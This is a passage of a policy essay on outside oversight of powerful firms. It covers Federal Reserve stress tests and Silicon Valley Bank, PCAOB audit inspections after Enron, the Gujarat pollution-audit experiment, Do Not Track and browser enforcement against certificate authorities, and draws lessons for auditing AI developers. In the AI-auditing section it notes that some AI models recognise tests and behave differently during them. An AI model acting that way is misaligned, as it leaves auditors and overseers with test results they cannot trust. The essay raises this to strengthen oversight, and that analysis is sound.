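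Officials projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the banks to raise a combined $75 billion or so. Nine did so without new government money. The test had two advantages over the SEC's programme. Investors could see the results, so a weak bank could not continue unnoticed, and the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that private investors would not, so officials could announce bad news without starting a panic. The banks still had some influence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Citigroup had persuaded officials to reduce its shortfall from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion, partly by counting deals it had not yet completed.

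Congress made stress tests annual in 2010. The Federal Reserve eventually used its own models to calculate the losses, and it could stop a bank from paying dividends if it was not satisfied with the bank's capital plan. It rejected Citigroup's plan in 2014.

A new international agreement, Basel III, raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. It also introduced a leverage ratio, which compares capital with all of a bank's assets, with no discount for those the bank considers safe. Basel III kept internal models but limited how far they could reduce a bank's capital requirement. American law already required banks that used models to meet requirements based on fixed risk weights as well. Common equity at the largest American banks rose from about 5.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets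 in early 2009 to about 12 per cent by the mid-2010s.

This is one of the clearer cases of outside institutions making powerful companies do something expensive for the public's benefit. The rules were compulsory, supervisors did much of the measuring, and a bank that fell short faced limits on what it could pay its shareholders. The rules also came just after a crisis that had left the banks dependent on public support and too weak to refuse.

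### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for all but the largest banks. This benefited Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress for such a change in 2015. Between 2019 and 2021 the bank's assets tripled to more than $200 billion, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose quickly in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

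Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks later. He blamed the bank's managers first, but was also unusually blunt about the Federal Reserve. He concluded that its supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming and, when they did find problems, had not made the bank fix them fast enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had noted weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding about them until November 2022. They had started work on an enforcement agreement that summer but had not finished it by March.

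In 2022, the bank's model showed that its exposure to interest rates was over its internal limit. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which lowered the measured risk without changing the actual risk.

The review blamed part of the delay on a change of attitude. Supervisors told the reviewers that in the years before the failure they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The SEC had handled Bear Stearns in a similar way, although the Federal Reserve had all the legal authority that Cox said the SEC lacked.

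The looser rules also mattered, though their effect is easy to overstate. The review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. It would also have faced Federal Reserve stress tests before 2024, when its first was due under the relaxed rules. But an earlier test might not have caught the problem, because the recession scenarios of those years assumed that interest rates would fall. When supervisors use a single scenario, a mistake in it can affect the tests of every bank. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that Barr's review was hurried and the work of one board member, and she called for an independent one.

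### Looser rules again

In July 2023 regulators proposed to complete Basel III in the United States and raise requirements at the largest banks by about 16 per cent. The banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements, and in September 2024 Barr said he would cut the increase for the biggest banks to about 9 per cent. The smaller increase had not taken effect when Bowman replaced Barr after the change of administration in 2025, and in March 2026 three regulators jointly proposed new rules and withdrew the 2023 plan. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed this as the end of years of back and forth.

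Regulators had already relaxed the leverage ratio in November 2025. The change reduced required capital by more than a quarter at the main banking subsidiaries of the largest groups, but by less than 2 per cent for the groups as a whole, which limits how much capital can leave them. Regulators had a reasonable argument for the change, because a ratio that treats government bonds like any other asset discourages banks from trading them, and the bond market needs banks to do so. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. The staff cuts may matter more than the change to the ratio, because slow supervision was the problem at Silicon Valley Bank.

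The Federal Reserve is also changing its stress tests. In June 2026 the largest banks lost less capital in the test than in any year since 2020, but the Fed had decided to leave their capital requirements unchanged while it redesigned the system (Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). In September its board voted 6 to 1 to seek public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

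In December 2024, banks had sued over the secrecy of the stress tests. Their complaint was fair, because the results determine how much capital a bank must hold, and few other rules that important are hidden from the companies that have to follow them. Publishing the models also lets outsiders find mistakes in them. But a bank that knows how the Federal Reserve will calculate its losses can choose assets whose losses the model underestimates. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues in *Correcting the Record on Leverage Reform* that banks cannot game modern capital rules, partly because regulators decide the stress tests "without any bank input". That argument is weaker now that banks can comment on the tests every year.

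The banks wanted looser rules and lobbied for them, but voters had also elected an administration that promised less regulation. To call this regulatory capture under the test that Carpenter and Moss propose, a critic would have to show that the industry's pressure, and not the election, moved policy away from the public interest. Fading memory of past crises probably plays a part as well. Each year without a crisis, the banks' accounts show the cost of holding capital but not the failures it prevented.

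The largest American banks must still hold much more capital than in 2007. On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final version of the March proposals before year-end (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). The Federal Reserve is also preparing to settle the extra capital requirement for banks whose failure would threaten the whole system, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

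## Company auditors from Enron to the present

Investors in Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank relied on accounts that an outside accounting firm had audited. American companies with publicly traded shares must have such an audit every year. The auditor tests a sample of the company's records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules and fairly present the company's finances. People who want outside audits of AI developers often use this system as a model. Its main weakness is that the company pays the auditor for work meant to benefit investors.

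### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, reported large profits in the late 1990s, partly by moving debts and bad investments into partnerships. Its own finance chief ran some of these partnerships. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. The non-audit work gave Enron's managers a way to punish a difficult auditor. A company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, and investors will wonder why, but it can give its consulting work to another firm without telling anyone.

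Andersen's partners knew that Enron's accounting was risky. In February 2001 they met to discuss whether to keep the company as a client, and decided to keep it. One partner's summary of the meeting mentioned that the fees might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to how Enron was accounting for some of its deals. Soon after the meeting, following complaints from Enron, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

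Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose them. The Houston partners who ran the Enron account had much more to lose, and they made most of the decisions. An auditor's size therefore offers little protection against the conflict of interest.

At the time, the large firms reviewed each other, and nobody outside the profession routinely inspected auditors. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review that came out a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Only four large firms remained (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), so regulators have since had good reason to avoid putting another out of business.

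### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few weeks after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to an even larger fraud. The Act made four main changes to the checking of company accounts:

- It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, write auditing standards and punish firms that break them. Public companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.
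- It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
- It gave the job of hiring, paying and supervising the auditor to an audit committee of independent directors, who do not manage the company.
- It required the chief executive and finance chief to certify the accounts personally. A wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison.

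Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although their directors now make the choice. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms periodically, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required only the partners in charge of the audit to rotate.

### Did inspection improve audits?

It is hard to measure directly whether audits improved, because a careless audit of honest accounts does no visible harm. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) instead measured how much share prices moved, over the three days around each earnings announcement, for a given gap between reported and expected earnings. If analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it reports $1.10, the share price should rise more when investors trust the figure than when they doubt it.

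The PCAOB's oversight reached companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial year ended. Gipper and colleagues compared companies that had large auditors with foreign companies that traded on American exchanges but had foreign auditors, whom the PCAOB did not inspect at first. After oversight began, investors responded almost 20 per cent more strongly to an earnings surprise of the same size. The increase was mostly among profitable companies, which the researchers expected because investors react little to the size of a loss.

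Other changes came in those years too, including the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors on their own initiative. It was stronger among companies exempt from the Act's rule on auditing internal controls. It also appeared among clients of small auditors, whose first PCAOB inspections were spread over three years when few other parts of the Act were taking effect.

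The study is good evidence that public oversight made accounts more believable. It cannot separate the effect of inspections from the effects of new standards and penalties, and Gipper and colleagues did not weigh the costs. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, although the PCAOB did not fund the work.

Some countries let PCAOB inspectors visit local audit firms, while others kept them out for years. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Clients dislike both, so these auditors seem to have become more willing to upset the people who pay them.

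PCAOB inspections mattered enough to KPMG that some of its senior staff cheated on them. Between 2015 and 2017 they obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and had colleagues recheck the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

### What a deficiency rate measures

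During 2025 the PCAOB reviewed parts of more than 880 audits at more than 200 firms, according to PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*. The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

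| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Auditors of brokerage firms do worse. Inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

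An audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts are correct. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not its books. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, stresses that findings rarely lead companies to correct their accounts. In 2025 this happened after one of 312 inspected audits, according to its *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. This is somewhat reassuring, but inspectors will miss some errors because they cannot see the books.

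The rates also do not describe all of a firm's audits. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) says that inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed because they looked risky and 12 at random, while a team working on special topics picked the other four. All three deficient audits were among the risky ones. The mix changes from year to year, and the PCAOB warns that results are not necessarily comparable over time or between firms.

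The combined rate for the four largest firms was 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It rose to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. It seems unlikely that the quality of their audits changed this much so quickly. Some of the movement probably comes from which audits the inspectors chose and how strict they were.

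### The PCAOB under new leadership

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the clause after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. In January 2026 it cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and the chairman's pay by 52 per cent.

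The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, explained the cut in a *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026). He called the PCAOB's mission crucial, but said the fee that funds it works as a tax on public companies and that regulators must not impose "excessive burdens on businesses". He had voted against the PCAOB's budget in 2007 because he thought the board members' salaries were too high.

Christina Ho, a departing board member, wanted deeper cuts. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, she pointed out that the budget had grown by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and that the PCAOB had underspent by an average of more than 7 per cent a year. By her estimate, the number of American firms registered with it had fallen by nearly a quarter since 2021, which she blamed on overly aggressive treatment of small firms. She also argued that if rising deficiency rates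 had justified hiring more staff, falling rates should justify having fewer. Her point about underspending is fair, but her argument from deficiency rates is weaker, because fewer inspectors might find fewer deficiencies whether or not the audits were good.

Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting and writes a newsletter about auditors, told CFO Dive that enforcement would suffer most from the cuts. In November the PCAOB approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It also planned to close its office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

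The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, formerly of Ernst & Young, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. He argues that a small sample of audits, not chosen statistically, gives an incomplete view of how a firm works (CFO Brew, *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). He is right about the sample, but PwC took much the same approach when it checked Facebook's privacy controls, and it missed what was happening to users' data. An inspector who rarely opens an audit could make the same mistake. In June the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest auditors employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

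George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for twelve years, suspects that inspections have already become softer. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that a fall from 20 to 8 per cent in a year would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. The PCAOB published a study of the improvement when the rate fell the year before, but this time it offered no explanation. The board also signed the four firms' reports over nine weeks, after signing all four on one day the year before. Kramer thinks this suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings.

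Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the draft reports secret. His calculation rules out luck, but the improvement could still come from better audits or a different choice of audits to inspect. Ernst & Young credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rate had also been falling before the new board arrived. But because the public cannot compare the drafts with the final reports, it has to take the improvement on trust, even though the inspections were supposed to make that unnecessary.

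### The Gujarat experiment

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies paying their own auditors, so its record cannot show what would happen if they did not. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010.

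Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Still, nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

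The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 to hire and pay their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
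3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those of the engineers earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system. The auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59 per cent over. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to arouse suspicion. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

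The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but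 in fewer than 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The experiment also lasted only two years, and plants might eventually have learned to bribe the engineers.

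The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. The bonus may have mattered, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began, while the pollution reported under the old system did not. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else might have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could keep the extra money without measuring anything, and checks would matter less if a plant could still hire the most lenient auditor.

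Increasing government inspections alone had less effect. In a parallel experiment, the researchers roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year at each plant. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, according to preliminary results in a companion report (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*).

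### Who would audit an AI developer

Several large AI developers have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose that outside experts verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against standards. They define four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a single system to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

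If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient as Andersen had. The pressure might be worse, because Andersen had more than 2,000 public companies as clients, while an auditor of the most capable models might have only four or five possible clients. The auditor's staff may also hope to work for one of them. A ban like Sarbanes-Oxley's on consulting for audit clients would help, since a firm that advises a developer on safety should not then audit the result.

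A stronger remedy would follow the Gujarat experiment. A public body could collect a fee from every large AI developer, assign auditors at random, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. An AI developer is much harder to understand than a textile plant, so each assignment would have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits. Developers could reasonably object to an auditor who also works for a rival or cannot keep secrets. The main practical difficulty is that few people outside the developers have the necessary skills, and random assignment achieves little with only two or three audit firms to choose from.

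An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending a model questions and reading its answers is not enough. They want auditors to be able to examine the model's internal workings, retrain it to see what it can be made to do, and read the developer's documents and test results. Each kind of access makes theft or leaks more likely, which is serious when the model is valuable or dangerous. Auditors could reduce that risk by working at the developer's offices and on its computers, as company auditors often do.

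Even good access may not be enough if the audited party knows when the test is coming. Auditors in Gujarat booked their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. KPMG wanted the PCAOB's lists of audits due for inspection for a similar reason. Some AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if the developer is honest, so an auditor would need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use as well as test results.

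The least developed part of these proposals is the standard auditors would use. Company auditors have detailed accounting rules, and auditors in Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant. There is no comparable agreement on how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, or on which tests would measure it. Developers have their own safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

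Some general standards already exist. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. But such standards, like Facebook's privacy assessments, mostly cover whether the organisation has suitable procedures.

Detailed rules would not solve every problem either. On 24 February 2023 KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion, and the bank failed two weeks later. The accounting rules let the bank leave most of the losses on its bonds out of its reported profits and capital, as long as it disclosed them elsewhere in the accounts. KPMG's opinion covered whether the accounts followed those rules, but many readers probably took it to mean that the bank was sound. AI auditors could start with narrower claims that a second team can check, such as that the developer ran a particular test on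 the version of the model it released.

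## Web standards: the tracking signal that failed and the certificate rules that held

Company auditors answer to a public agency, but private standards bodies write most of the web's technical rules. In the 2010s, one of these bodies tried and failed to give people a way to stop companies tracking them across websites. In the same decade, browser makers enforced strict rules on the firms that certify websites' identities and pushed one of the largest out of the business.

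### Do Not Track

A web page usually contains material from companies other than the site's operator, such as adverts, invisible images and "like" buttons. When a browser fetches these items, each company can learn which page the user is reading. A company with items on thousands of sites can combine a person's visits into a record of their interests and use it to sell advertising.

Do Not Track was meant to let people object to tracking once instead of at every site. If a user switched on the setting, the browser sent the message "DNT: 1" with every request for a page or an advert. FTC staff had called for something of this kind in December 2010. Microsoft and Apple added the signal to their browsers in spring 2011, and Google followed in November 2012, according to LWN, a technology news site.

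The Do Not Track signal was only a request. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of the specification, left open what a site had to do when it received the signal. A site that ignored it broke no rule, and the user would probably never find out.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, set up a working group in September 2011. Browser makers, advertisers and privacy groups took part but could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Many advertisers were willing to stop using people's browsing records to choose adverts, but wanted to keep collecting the records for purposes such as market research. Privacy groups wanted the collection to stop.

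The definition of tracking that the group eventually published covers data about a person's activity "across multiple distinct contexts", where a context is everything that one company controls. A newspaper could therefore record whatever a reader did on its own site. A company that owned many popular services could also follow people across all of them, as long as users could easily discover the common owner.

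The default setting caused another dispute. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents advertising trade associations, promised at the White House that its members would honour the signal. A few months later Microsoft announced that the next Internet Explorer would send it unless the user switched it off. The alliance replied that its members did not have to honour a choice that a browser maker had made for users. The draft standard required a deliberate choice by the user, which supported the alliance's position. But advertisers also had a commercial reason to object, since a signal that few people switched on would cost them much less than one that most people sent by default.

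The alliance left the working group in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that Peter Swire, who had co-chaired the group until earlier that month, doubted that the group could succeed. It also reported that in a poll of the group's members, privacy advocates and advertisers wanted to end the talks, while Microsoft wanted to continue.

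Some sites honoured the signal for a while. Yahoo stopped in 2014 and Twitter in 2017, and neither faced a penalty. By 2018 every major browser could send the signal (W3C, *Do Not Track and the GDPR*, 2018), but few sites acted on it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 for lack of adoption.

### California makes the signal binding

California's privacy law lets residents tell a company to stop selling or sharing their data, and its regulations require companies to accept a browser signal as that instruction. Publishers, browser makers and privacy groups launched such a signal, Global Privacy Control, in 2020. Its technical design is almost the same as Do Not Track's.

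The law also provided definitions that the working group could not agree on. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored the signal and committed other violations. The state's attorney general treated Sephora's sharing of customer data with advertising and analytics companies as a "sale", according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

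In February 2026 Disney paid $2.75 million, then the largest penalty under the law (Clark Hill's *California Imposes Largest CCPA Fine to Date on Disney* (2026)). The attorney general alleged that when a logged-in customer sent the signal, Disney applied it only to the device and streaming service the customer was using (Mondaq's *California Attorney General Announces Largest CCPA Settlement*). The following month the state's privacy agency fined PlayOn Sports, a youth sports media company, $1.1 million in a case that also involved ignored signals (Mondaq's *Youth Sports Media Company to Pay $1.10 Million Fine*).

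These are small sums. Disney takes in $2.75 million about every fifteen minutes. Enforcement has grown anyway, partly because it takes little effort. An official can open a website with the signal switched on and see which advertising companies the page still contacts. Daniel Meyerson, a privacy consultant, called it "an easy check" in Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*. But testing one browser would not have shown what Disney did with the same customer's data on a television.

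California, Colorado and Connecticut now investigate together. From 1 January 2027, every browser must offer Californians an opt-out signal in a setting that "a reasonable person" can find and configure (Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025)). When the governor signed this law in October 2025, Firefox already had such a signal, but Chrome users had to install an extension. The year before, he had vetoed a similar bill that also covered phone operating systems. Phone apps remain outside the scheme (Alston & Bird's *California Privacy Regulators Signal Increased Scrutiny of Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026)).

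The settlements show that some large companies ignored a binding signal for years, but not how many sites obey it now. Still, a company that ignores the signal risks an investigation, a risk no company faced under Do Not Track.

### What a certificate proves

When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. If a certificate comes from any other authority, the browser shows a full-page warning, which most businesses could not tolerate even briefly.

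Someone with a false certificate for a bank's website can pose as the bank if they can also intercept a customer's traffic, as a government or the operator of a rogue wifi hotspot might. The browser gives no warning, and the impostor can read messages and collect passwords. Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any site, so a bank that chooses a careful authority is still exposed to other authorities' mistakes. In 2011 browsers trusted about 600 authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

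Certificate authorities have much the same conflict of interest as company auditors. Websites pay them and want certificates quickly and cheaply, while most of the harm from a careless check falls on visitors. Authorities and browser makers write the rules together in a private body, the CA/Browser Forum. Authorities follow the rules because browser makers can remove them from their lists of trusted authorities.

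### DigiNotar, 2011

In the summer of 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates for 344 domain names (IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*). Somebody used them to spy on email and web browsing in Iran. The usual estimate of 300,000 victims is rough because it comes from counting browsers' requests to check certificates.

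An outside auditor had assessed DigiNotar every year, yet investigators found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus software. DigiNotar had discovered some of the false certificates and revoked them without telling browser makers. Google had programmed Chrome to accept certificates for Google's own sites from only certain authorities. An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack in late August, after Chrome rejected a false Google certificate.

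Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, explained in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) that DigiNotar had failed to notify it, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar had issued for government websites. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurances, and Mozilla removed those certificates too. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

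Comodo, a much larger certificate authority, had suffered a similar attack in March, but browsers continued to trust it. It had reported the attack immediately and contained it, which is a good reason for leniency. It also had about a quarter of the market, and ENISA observed that an authority of that size might be too large to fail.

### Public logs

DigiNotar had no complete record of the false certificates, so browser makers could not block them one by one. Google's engineers developed a remedy called Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit each new certificate to public logs run by several independent organisations, and each log returns a signed receipt. Many browsers now reject any certificate that lacks receipts from at least two logs. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

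The logs soon exposed improper certificates from Symantec, a security company and one of the largest certificate authorities. In 2015 Symantec admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without permission from the organisations named on them, including Google. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec found a further 164 for real websites and 2,458 for domain names nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

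A public record of certificates protects a site only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without permission for an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare and hosts one of its widely used services. Cloudflare operates certificate logs and sells a monitoring service, but it did not notice the certificates until outsiders told it in September 2025 (Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025)). Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, while Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not.

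### Symantec, 2017 and 2018

In January 2017 a post on a public mailing list identified more suspicious Symantec certificates. In March Google wrote that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision, and that the number of certificates in doubt had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and that no consumer had suffered harm.

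Google could not reject Symantec's certificates all at once, as browser makers had done with DigiNotar's. In early 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates. If Chrome had rejected them overnight, a large part of the web would have stopped working normally, and people would have learned to click past the warnings. Google proposed to withdraw trust gradually, but one site owner still objected that it was punishing more than 30,000 "innocent bystanders".

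Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave websites until April 2018 to replace Symantec's older certificates and until October 2018 to replace the rest. Symantec lost its place as a certificate authority but was well paid for the business, which it sold to a rival, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. DigiCert's share of websites rose from 2 per cent at the start of 2017 to 15 per cent a year later, according to W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026).

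### Entrust, 2024

Entrust's downfall began with a minor mistake. In March 2024 a Google engineer reported that more than 20,000 of its certificates lacked a required web link to its policies. Entrust replied that the omission harmed nobody, that replacing the certificates would burden thousands of customers, and that it would keep issuing certificates without the link. After Google's staff objected in the public discussion, Entrust backed down in about nine hours. Censys' *How the removal of Entrust from Chrome’s Root Store will Affect the Internet* describes the exchange.

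Entrust was probably right that the missing link was harmless, but an authority that decides for itself which rules matter is hard to rely on. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) also cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome rejected any Entrust certificate issued after 11 November 2024, and Mozilla followed from 1 December. Older certificates remained valid until they expired. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in January 2025.

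| Authority | Share of certificates | Browser makers act | Full effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Very small | August 2011 | Within days | Bankrupt |
| Symantec | Over 30% in 2015 | March 2017 | October 2018 | Sold to DigiCert |
| Entrust | Under 0.1% in 2024 | June 2024 | November 2024, new certificates only | Sold to Sectigo |

Entrust mattered more than its small market share suggests, because many banks and government offices used it. Even so, browser makers took by far the longest to remove the largest authority. The market is now more concentrated than it was then. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, had a 67.5 per cent share in November 2026. Most of its customers renew automatically, which would make switching easier, but browser makers have never tried to remove an authority used by two-thirds of websites.

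### Why the certificate rules held

A computer can check many of the certificate rules, such as whether a required field is present, and a site owner knows whether it asked for a certificate. Nobody could check compliance with Do Not Track in this way, because companies use data on their own computers and the parties had not agreed on what was forbidden.

Certificate authorities also could not treat the penalty as a routine business expense, because an authority that browsers reject has almost nothing left to sell to public websites. Browser makers control access to those websites' audience, as the Hollywood studios did for films when they owned the best cinemas.

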